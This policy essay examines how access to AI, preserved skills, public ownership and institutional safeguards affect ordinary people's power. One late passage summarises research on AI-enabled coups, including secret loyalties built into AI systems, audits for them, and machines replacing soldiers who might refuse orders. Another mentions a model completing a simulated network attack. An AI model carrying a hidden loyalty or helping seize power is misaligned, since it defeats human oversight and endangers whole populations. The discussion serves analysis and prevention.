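Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published it a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

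Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. The research institute Epoch AI found an average of four months in early 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity. These figures compare only models the public can use, and developers may have better ones that they have not released.

Open-weight developers can hold back abilities too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell modestly, from 90.5% to 81%. If a developer finds a dangerous ability after publishing a model, it can't take the copies back.

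People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, but its developer may stop publishing new ones. Some of these developers also have far less computing power than their rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot, which develops Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to American chips overseas, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A campaign group in Nairobi that relies on Kimi therefore depends indirectly on licensing decisions in Washington. If Moonshot lost those chips, the group would keep the model it has, but might fall further behind groups with better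 ones.

### What is access worth in politics?

Losing chatbots might not make it much harder for people to learn ordinary political information. In the AI Security Institute's British trials, people learned as much from a search engine as from a chatbot. AI is more likely to matter for political tasks that take more reading, writing or coordination than volunteers can manage.

Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public discusses an issue and makes recommendations, usually have 50 to 200 members because they need trained facilitators. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could let far more people take part in public deliberation, at little extra cost per person, by prompting them to reconsider hasty comments, summarising thousands of contributions and moderating abuse. They warn that AI summaries tend to leave out minority views, which could mislead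 an assembly about what its own members think.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested part of this idea in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on a political question. An AI system then drafted a statement for the group to endorse and revised it using their criticisms. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. The mediators were not professionals, so this does not show that AI is better than a skilled mediator. A council also would not have to act on a statement, even if everyone in the group endorsed it.

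Individuals may benefit most from access to AI in casework, which means helping people deal with officials or companies. In *Enhancing Human Persuasion With Large Language Models* (2023), Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied complaints to a US regulator about banks and lenders. Complaints probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief. The software used to detect AI writing makes mistakes, and people who use AI may have been better at complaining anyway, but Shin and Kim's experiments also suggested that AI made complaints more persuasive.

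AI can also write convincing emails to politicians. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI's emails was less than 2 percentage points lower than for the students' emails.

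These experiments used models that are now very old; Tessler's system was based on one from 2022. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could already run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that the real gap might be longer. Citizens who could use only small open-weight models could therefore probably still do everything in these experiments.

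There is less evidence on political research, but AI could be valuable there. People in the Tennessee coal counties needed a special study to find out how little tax the landowning companies paid. AI agents could compare ownership and tax records in every county in the country where those records are public. Residents would still need to petition, sue or vote to change anything. AI improves people's ability to organise much more than their leverage. For example, a better-drafted petition probably would not have made the House of Commons listen to the Chartists in 1842.

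### One agent against a thousand

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* (2026) that unequal access to AI agents could give some people more power than others. Some people may have no access to agents, while others may have fewer or worse ones. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each handling part of a task. Someone who can pay for that is in effect directing a workforce. Agents may also negotiate and compete directly with one another, so a tenant's agent could have to bargain with a landlord's better one.

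Their paper is an argument about where agents may lead, and they say researchers have barely begun to measure such inequalities. They also expect agents to help weaker groups in some ways, such as by filling in benefit forms or managing a campaign. One reply to their worry is that AI is spreading quickly and getting cheaper. About 53% of people had used generative AI within three years of its arrival, according to Stanford HAI. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below competing American models. New abilities can spread quickly too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave only a few organisations access to a Mythos-class model,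 then released a version with safeguards to the public less than three months later.

Whether cheap AI helps the weaker side depends on the task. Suppose a developer submits a 400-page planning application with 12 mistakes. The residents could not afford to have it checked before, but now one AI agent finds 9 of the mistakes for a few pounds. The developer can afford a thousand agents, but they could find at most three more, so cheap AI brings the residents most of the way to equality. Sharp and colleagues cite research which found that each additional agent helps less when the agents are all alike.

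But when groups compete for attention, cheaper AI can leave their relative positions unchanged. If the residents' agents send the council 100 comments and the developer's send 900, the residents have a tenth of the total. If the price of AI then falls by 90%, both can send ten times as many, but the residents still have a tenth and everyone has ten times as much to read.

Something similar happened in 2017, before chatbots existed, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The New York attorney general's office found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student produced 7.7 million against it. The student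 nearly matched the industry campaign, but genuine comments became much harder to notice, and the commission repealed the rules.

The same model can also be worth more to one user than to another. A ministry can point its agents at tax files, police records and camera footage that citizens cannot see. Sharp and colleagues point out that banks, cloud companies and software platforms can decide whose agents may connect to their systems. The user's skill matters too. Sharp and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, that gave small-business owners an AI adviser. It made no difference on average, because owners who were already doing well gained and those who were struggling did worse. In other studies they cite, AI helped inexperienced workers most, so equal access does not always favour people who are already ahead. But those workers were doing fairly standard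 tasks for an employer, whereas people in a political contest face opponents who can also use AI.

### Losing access and never having had it

People who lose access to AI may end up worse off than if they had never had it. A tenants' union, for example, might hand the job of answering members' letters from volunteers to an AI agent, and find that within two years the volunteers have left. If a company then cuts off the union's access, nobody is left to answer the letters, whereas a union that never used AI still has its volunteers. Sharp and colleagues expect people with the fewest alternatives to depend on agents most, so interruptions would hurt them most. The union could protect itself by keeping a second supplier, a downloaded model and a few people who can still do the work.

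Those precautions would not help a union that has always had one agent against the landlords' thousand. It would keep its access but might lose more cases each year without knowing why. A sudden cut-off affects many people on the same day and gives them an obvious grievance, as Anthropic's customers had in June 2026. People who have always had worse agents than their opponents may see only separate defeats, and are less likely to protest together.

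## Which policies would keep skills and tools widely spread?

A tenants' union that keeps a second supplier and trained volunteers has to pay for them every year, even though it may never need them. Governments could cover some of that cost and make it harder for companies, and for themselves, to cut off people's access to technology. Aviation provides the best-studied attempt to preserve a skill that machines have mostly taken over.

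### Flying by hand

Computers control an airliner for most of a normal flight, but the pilots have to take over if the computers fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires airlines to train pilots to handle emergencies such as a stall by hand, but it only gives advice about manual flying on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions permit, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), also non-binding, adds that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually.

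Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious because practising manual flying with passengers on board carries some risk. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

Some flying skills last much longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two ever practised with all the aids off. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers usually do for them. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach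 and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They still knew how to work the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also turned off the warning system without telling the pilots, then made some instruments fail. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

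These pilots were volunteers, and good pilots may be more likely to volunteer. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues instead tested 57 pilots scheduled by an airline, almost all of them chosen at random. The pilots had to land by hand after the autopilot failed, and those with far more experience did worse than the others.

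| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying experience | 15,020 hours | 3,374 hours |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots who strayed outside licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference. *Flying the Needles* (2016) dealt with part of this problem by testing 126 captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Recent practice predicted their flying performance better than total experience did.

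Pilots may not notice that their manual flying is getting worse. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots thought they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence.

### Does practice bring a skill back?

Practice seems to restore hand-eye skills quickly. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, taught 38 beginners to keep a simulated aircraft steady, then retested them after breaks of up to six months. Their skill faded quickly at first, then more slowly, and they regained it faster than they had learned it. A short refresher may therefore be enough for someone who once had such a skill, but it would do much less for someone who never learned it.

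There is less evidence that practice restores the thinking skills. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 pilots, some of whom had not flown for up to two years. Knowledge of how the automated systems work seemed to fade most, but time away from flying was not the only cause. Each group had only eight pilots, so the results give only a rough idea of what fades first.

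Pilots may practise manual flying too little if airlines leave it up to them. In an airline survey described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), respondents said pilots avoided flying by hand because monitoring software might flag their mistakes. They also said that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones, so those who most needed practice got the least. The airlines disagreed about whether to require practice. A requirement could help, but only if pilots can make small mistakes while practising without fear of punishment.

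### Learning first, AI later

To prevent never-skilling, schools and employers could teach people to do a task unaided before giving them AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a proposal, published in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026, to train doctors this way. Trainees would first learn to reason without AI, then learn when to doubt it, and only then use it under supervision. The proposal rests on learning theory and on studies outside medicine, because nobody has direct evidence from medical training.

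Schools already do something similar with calculators. England has not allowed them in its national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds since 2014, and pupils taking the main exam at 16 sit one paper without a calculator and two with one. But a ban in lessons may be unnecessary, since a 2003 review of 54 studies by Aimee Ellington found that using calculators did not hinder pupils in developing mathematical skills. This finding may not apply to AI, because a chatbot can do the whole problem, while a calculator still leaves the pupil to work out which calculation to do.

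Tests without AI would show whether people can still work unaided, and would give them a reason to learn. The consultancy Gartner predicted that half of the world's organisations would require such tests by the end of 2026. But a teacher who replaced an essay with a 15-minute oral exam would need 25 hours to test a class of 100 students. Some disabled students would also need exemptions because they rely on AI to read or write.

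### Which civic skills are worth paying for?

Airlines have a strong reason to worry about pilots losing manual flying skills, because a crash is sudden and public. If a country's auditors became unable to examine accounts without AI, the loss might go unnoticed for years. Auditing is therefore a good candidate for protection, especially as it takes a long time to relearn. So is deciding benefit claims, because a government could misuse a system that no official understood. Running a meeting needs less state support, since people can relearn it by doing it.

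Germany already keeps the skill of running an election and counting votes widespread. In 2009 its constitutional court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election, because voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. Germany went back to paper ballots, and more than 600,000 volunteers now run polling stations and count votes at a federal election.

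Keeping officials in practice at deciding cases without AI could require only a modest increase in staff. For example, a benefits office with 20 officials who each work 150 hours a month and spend 15 minutes checking each AI draft can handle 12,000 cases a month. If the law required them to decide 2% of those cases without AI, and each of these took an extra hour, the office would need another 240 hours a month, or about 1.6 more officials (8% more staff). Each official would decide about a dozen cases a month without AI.

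The unaided cases could also reveal problems with the AI. Suppose the office picks them at random, and officials approve 80% of them but only 70% of the cases the AI drafts. With 240 unaided cases, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so somebody should find out why.

Taxpayers would have to pay for this, because claimants can't. Paying reporters to practise reading budgets would be riskier, since a government could withdraw the money from newspapers that criticised it. Governments should limit any tests to officials and never bring back literacy tests for voters.

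### Models that no company can withdraw

Governments can make AI harder to take away from people by allowing developers to publish open-weight models or by paying for public ones. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers still set their own licence terms. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

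Switzerland has paid for a model with fewer restrictions. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, built Apertus and publish its code, its trained parameters and details of its training data. They released version 1.5 in July 2026. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements.

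Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes an engineer's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Version 1.5 was better than the first, but it still made more claims that its sources did not support than commercial models did. Liip has not yet used it for clients.

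Training Apertus took more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and over a million francs' worth of electricity, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. Switzerland had bought the chips before the United States restricted their export. People can keep using their copies of Apertus, but the Swiss may need American permission to train a much better successor.

The United States has instead concentrated on giving researchers computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and helped more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. GovExec (2026) reports that the programme is becoming permanent, and a new centre to run it will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). Researchers could use the programme to study how AI affects skills, but a tenants'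 association cannot use it to check a planning application. The programme also relies on companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which could stop contributing. MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish the programme in law.

### Spreading the means of attack

An AI model that can find flaws in a town's software can help the town fix them or help a criminal break in. Once a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back.

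Kimi K3 shows that this danger is real. British and American government testers gave it a foothold in a simulated company network that they had deliberately made vulnerable. It completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was much worse at such tasks than the leading American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot published the model soon afterwards.

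For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried a compromise by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reported in The Next Web that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test by 9.5 percentage points to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous version. Moonshot therefore gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made. One likely reason is that attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Someone with enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

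Supporters of open release can reply that criminals also misuse closed models, that small hospitals and campaign groups need good tools to defend themselves, and that it would also be dangerous for a few companies to have exclusive control of powerful AI. Much depends on whether defenders can act first. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, though many customers take months to install the fix. The case for withholding a model is stronger if it could help someone make a biological weapon, because there is no comparable fix for people's bodies.

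Delaying the release of a powerful model is probably a better compromise than only removing training data. Developers could give defenders early access and publish the model only after the defenders have had time to prepare. Citizens would lose little from the delay in most political work, but they would lose more in contests against opponents who had the newest agents. Developers might also keep extending the delay to protect their profits.

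### Repair, cash and paper

Right-to-repair laws make manufacturers supply owners and independent mechanics with parts, tools and manuals. Since 2024, Colorado has required this for farm equipment, whose owners often had to wait for a dealer with the right software. Oregon's law also bans manufacturers from using software to block working replacement parts in many devices. EU countries had until 31 July 2026 to apply a right-to-repair directive that covers products such as phones and washing machines.

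Manufacturers object that repair laws may let outsiders make unsafe repairs or disable protections against theft. Anti-theft locks can be useful. In 2022, Russian troops stole farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and took some of it to Chechnya, where a remote lock kept it from working. But a company that can lock machinery remotely can also disable a tractor its rightful owner is using. Repair laws would help people maintain a computer that runs an open-weight model, but would not protect them from losing access to a model on a company's servers.

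Cash lets people buy things when electronic payments fail, as Spaniards and Portuguese found during the blackout of April 2025. People can also use it when a government has banks freeze their accounts, as Canada's did in 2022 with more than 200 accounts linked to protests by truckers and others against pandemic rules. In October 2024 Norway strengthened people's right to pay cash in shops. Cash also makes tax evasion easier, and shops and banks have to pay to handle it.

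Paper ballots let people check a computer's count after an election. In November 2020, officials in the US state of Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand. They confirmed that Joe Biden had won and found about 2,600 ballots in one county that officials had missed in the first count. Nearly all American votes now leave a paper record. Hand counts are slow and prone to mistakes, so paper works best as a check on machines.

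### Can a court keep the internet on?

India's Supreme Court set limits on internet shutdowns after the government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, argued that the shutdown made it impossible to publish. In January 2020 the court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, and that it had to publish its orders and show that each was necessary and proportionate. But the court did not order the government to restore service. Slow mobile internet returned later that month for a list of approved websites, and high-speed mobile service came back only in February 2021.

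India later limited each shutdown order to 15 days, but officials could issue one order after another. The state of Manipur did this in 2023 to keep mobile internet off for most of seven months. India still had dozens of shutdowns in 2025. The ruling gave people better grounds to sue, but a case can take months, and a government may need the internet off for only a few days.

In 2019, Sudan's ruling generals cut off mobile internet. Abdelazim Hassan, a lawyer, sued his phone company over his own contract and, within three weeks of the shutdown, won back access for himself alone. Other plaintiffs then won a wider order, and service returned in July. The generals had agreed to share power with the opposition days earlier, which may have mattered more than the court rulings.

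Campaigners are still trying to strengthen the law. Access Now reports that Bangladesh has taken steps towards outlawing internet shutdowns, and that organisations in Kenya have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court. Laws like these take away a tool that governments say they need against riots and exam cheating. They are most likely to work where officials already obey judges, so they would have done little for Iranians in January 2026.

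### Why fallbacks disappear

Companies under competitive pressure tend to drop fallbacks even when these would save society more than they cost. Suppose a company handles a city's benefit payments and spends £100,000 a year on staff who could make the payments by hand. Each year there is a 2% chance that the computers fail for weeks. Without the staff, such a failure would cost the company £1 million and residents £9 million. On average, the staff therefore save the company £20,000 a year, far less than they cost, but save the company and residents combined £200,000 a year. A rival without these staff can also offer the city a lower price.

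The same pressure affects training. Drago and Laine expect it to make companies stop hiring junior staff once AI can do their work more cheaply. Junior staff later become experts, but each company would rather hire experts that someone else has trained.

Public institutions also drop skills that seem out of date. The US Naval Academy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. It had help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject.

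A city can remove a careless bidder's advantage by requiring every bidder to keep a fallback and test it each year. Without the tests, companies could list staff who had forgotten how to do the work. Governments can also pay for fallbacks directly. Finland funds emergency stocks through a charge on energy. It kept them after the Cold War, when Sweden ran down most of its own, and had medical masks ready for the pandemic in 2020, although some were old. A similar charge on AI services could pay for practice in working without AI, but companies would probably pass much of the cost on to their customers.

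## Which policies would keep ordinary people's bargaining power?

Trained fallback staff help a society cope when machines fail, but they give most people little bargaining power if the powerful no longer need those people's work. Economists, unions and AI researchers have proposed policies that might do more. We can judge each policy by whether a government or company could easily take back what it gives people, and whether it would still protect them once nobody needed their work. A right to strike, for example, can be hard to repeal, but a strike puts no pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers' work.

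### A payment or a share?

A government could replace lost wages with a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with or without a job. The American guaranteed-income trial gives no sign that this would make people politically passive. But a government that funds the payment from each year's taxes can also cut it each year. People could instead own part of the companies that profit from AI. Their income would then rise with automation, and to take it away, a government would have to seize property, which would alarm other owners.

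However, people can sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them in investment funds that collapsed, and a small group of businessmen ended up with the best companies. A public fund can hold the shares so that people can't sell them in a bad year, but then politicians decide how to use the income.

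Swedish unions tried to turn their bargaining power into ownership while they still had it. In 1976 their economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies give new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that the unions would control. A company earning 10% a year on its capital would issue shares worth 2% of that capital each year, so the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election. They had paid nothing directly to individual Swedes, so few people lost money when the funds closed.

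### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund pays individuals. In 1976 Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, most of which come from oil, into the fund. The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, or about $120,000 per resident. The state constitution protects the principal, which is saved permanently, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the earnings, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

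Every eligible resident has received an equal yearly dividend from those earnings since 1982. The legal formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, halves it and divides the result by the number of recipients. If the fund had earned $3 billion in each of those years, 630,000 people would get $2,500 each.

For a long time politicians did not dare to touch this money. In 1999 they asked voters whether to use some of the fund to balance the state budget, and 83% said no, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. The governor and most legislators had supported the idea. But in 2016, after oil prices crashed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends.

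One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 vote had allowed the legislature to commit the earnings to dividends permanently, with no possibility of a veto. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the earnings have to go through the ordinary budget, in which legislators choose the amount and the governor can reduce it. Alaskans therefore had no legal right to the next dividend, even after more than thirty years of payments. Politicians no longer follow the dividend formula, although it is still in law.

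| Year | Dividend | Approximate dividend under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,000 |
| 2019 | $1,600 | $3,000 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | $3,800 |

Recipients fought back at the next election, in 2018, when Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the formula and repay the earlier cuts. The Juneau Empire reported the promise in *Begich, Dunleavy stand at dividend divide in final debate*. But an Alaskan governor can only reduce the amount the legislature sets, not raise it. In the Office of the Governor of Alaska's *8.19.19 HB 2001 Remarks* (2019), Dunleavy complained that majorities in both houses opposed the full dividend.

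*Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) reports that in 2018 legislators began using the fund's earnings to help balance the budget as well as to pay dividends. The fund now supplies more than 66% of the state's general revenue, so a larger dividend means higher taxes or less money for services such as schools. The state spends only about a sixth of its annual draw from the fund on dividends. *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* (Miami Herald) reports that the House passed the latest budget by 21 votes to 19, and that the minority wanted larger dividends.

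Walker ran for governor again in 2026 but did not win. He proposed replacing the dividend with a single payment of $10,000, as Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. That is about ten years of dividends at the recent level, or less than three under the formula, and Alaskans not yet born would get nothing. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, wants the constitution to reserve half of each year's draw for residents, which at present would be a little over $3,000 each. In *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (2026), he reports that the governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider compromise.

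The dividend may also encourage people to vote. James, Rivera and Smith (2022) estimate that a 10% increase in the payment, about $182, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among poor, young and minority voters. However, all Alaskans get the same sum in any one year, so the dividend's effect is hard to separate from that of other events that year. The guaranteed-income trial found no increase in turnout, perhaps because no election could change the amount people received.

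Alaskans delayed cuts to their Permanent Fund dividends for years but could not prevent them, even though they still worked, voted and paid for election campaigns. The fund's principal survived the same budget crises because legislators could not spend it without amending the state constitution. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would therefore need constitutional protection for people's payments as well as for its principal.

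### Taxing AI before governments depend on it

Most countries have no oil fund to build on and would have to raise the money from AI. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. AI companies often charge by the token, and the tax would be a percentage of that charge. If someone in Argentina bought $100 worth of AI work from an American company and the tax was 10%, Argentina's government would get $10, wherever the model ran.

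The cloud companies whose computers run the models would count the tokens and report them. If no reliable count were available, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use, as Norway taxes oil at standard prices so that companies cannot understate their income. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods still need to be worked out. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own machines. They suggest monitoring advanced chips to prevent this, but the monitoring could also help a government find dissidents who run their own models.

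The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would presumably pay nothing, so the tax would do little to protect clerks' jobs. Revenue could also shrink as AI gets cheaper. A 10% tax raises $6 on a $60 task, but 10 cents if the price falls to $1.

Irwin and colleagues share Drago and Laine's worry about states that live on AI revenue, so they want governments to act soon. In comparing these states with oil states, they wrongly claim that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Their argument for acting soon is more convincing, because voters can demand more while they still have leverage. But a token tax would itself make the government depend on AI revenue, so voters would need to win a legal right to some of the money at the same time.

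Irwin and colleagues also suggest collecting a token tax only once AI profits become very large, which would reduce the harm to innovation. But the law would then have to survive for years while the companies it targeted grew richer and lobbied against it. No country has tried a token tax. Irwin and colleagues recommend that several countries act together, because the United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they taxed large digital companies.

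### Bargaining over AI at work

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, recommend stronger unions and a say for workers in how companies introduce technology. American video game performers won such a say in July 2025, after a strike of more than ten months. Game companies can use recordings to make digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or movements. Under the new contract, a company has to explain how it will use a replica and get the performer's consent. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so the company cannot use their replicas to make new material. About 95% of the union members who voted approved the deal.

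The strike clause preserves some of the performers' leverage, because a strike puts little pressure on a company that can keep using digital copies of the strikers. It helps less against an artificial voice that does not copy any one person. Consent to copy one performer can also take work away from others. In May 2025 the union, SAG-AFTRA, complained to the federal labour board that a company had used AI to voice Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite* without bargaining first. The family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who had made the voice famous, had agreed to the use of AI.

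American dockworkers got stronger protection after closing ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Their contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment until 2030. But both contracts will expire, and what these workers get next will depend on how much employers still need them.

Workers' seats on company boards do not expire in this way. German law gives workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 500 employees, and half if there are more than 2,000. Even with half the seats, workers can be outvoted, because the shareholders can choose the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie.

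*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, measured the effects of such seats. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring worker representatives at newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept the requirement for existing ones. The paper compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Those with worker representatives outsourced less, but did not pay similar workers more. They also had more capital per worker, so the representatives evidently did not stop companies from investing in machines.

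Worker representatives may still have influenced which machines their companies bought, and they would have heard about plans early. That could help workers bargain over AI. But a company with no employees would have nobody to elect representatives, so public or personal ownership would preserve people's bargaining power for longer.

### People who can refuse an order

Soldiers sometimes refuse to attack their own people, a protection that automation could remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace soldiers with loyal machines. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others then put in charge of weapons. Or a small group could keep for itself the AI most useful for planning a coup.

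Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and have auditors check it for secret loyalties. They want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems, so that no one group can outwit the rest. They also say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should be able to direct enough of it to seize power.

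A made-up example shows why it matters how many people a ruler needs. Suppose an illegal order works only if ten commanders obey, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI allows two operators to do the same job, the chance that both obey is 64%. If the ruler can also choose operators who are each only 2% likely to refuse, it rises to 96%. Real commanders watch one another, so both refusal and obedience can spread.

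A law requiring a human in the post may not be enough. If the operator approves hundreds of AI decisions a day and loses her job when she objects, she has no real power. Governments could make refusal more realistic by having an independent body appoint the operators, protecting them from dismissal and letting them stop the system. Governments could also test operators with fake unlawful orders. If nobody refused any of 50 such orders, they would learn that the safeguard doesn't work before a real emergency.

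Some of these protections already exist. German law forbids soldiers to obey an order that would involve committing a crime. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, it does not require a person to approve every attack, and a defence secretary can rewrite it.

Limits on police technology have been easy to change too. In late 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill people in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. In 2024, the city's voters loosened its surveillance rules, allowing police to try new technology for a year before the supervisors approve a policy for it.

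### Citizens' assemblies with real powers

An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could give people influence that does not depend on their work. Its power depends largely on what politicians are required to do with its recommendations.

In 2004 an assembly of 160 people in the Canadian province of British Columbia proposed a new voting system. The government had promised in advance to put any such proposal to a referendum, and it did. Almost 58% voted for the change, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. The proposals from France's climate convention of 2019–20 had less protection. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass them on "without a filter", then dropped or weakened many.

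The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. A council of citizens chooses the topics, and the regional parliament has to discuss each assembly's recommendations and explain any it rejects. An assembly would have more power if the constitution let it call a referendum, because politicians could not then ignore the assembly. But assemblies have no army or money of their own, so they would still depend on officials to carry out the result.

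### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine combine many of these ideas in a programme with three parts. The first is to avert disasters, because they expect a public frightened by one to accept rules that put all powerful AI under one authority. They want governments to pay for protective technology, such as tools that screen orders of synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new diseases and rewrite insecure software.

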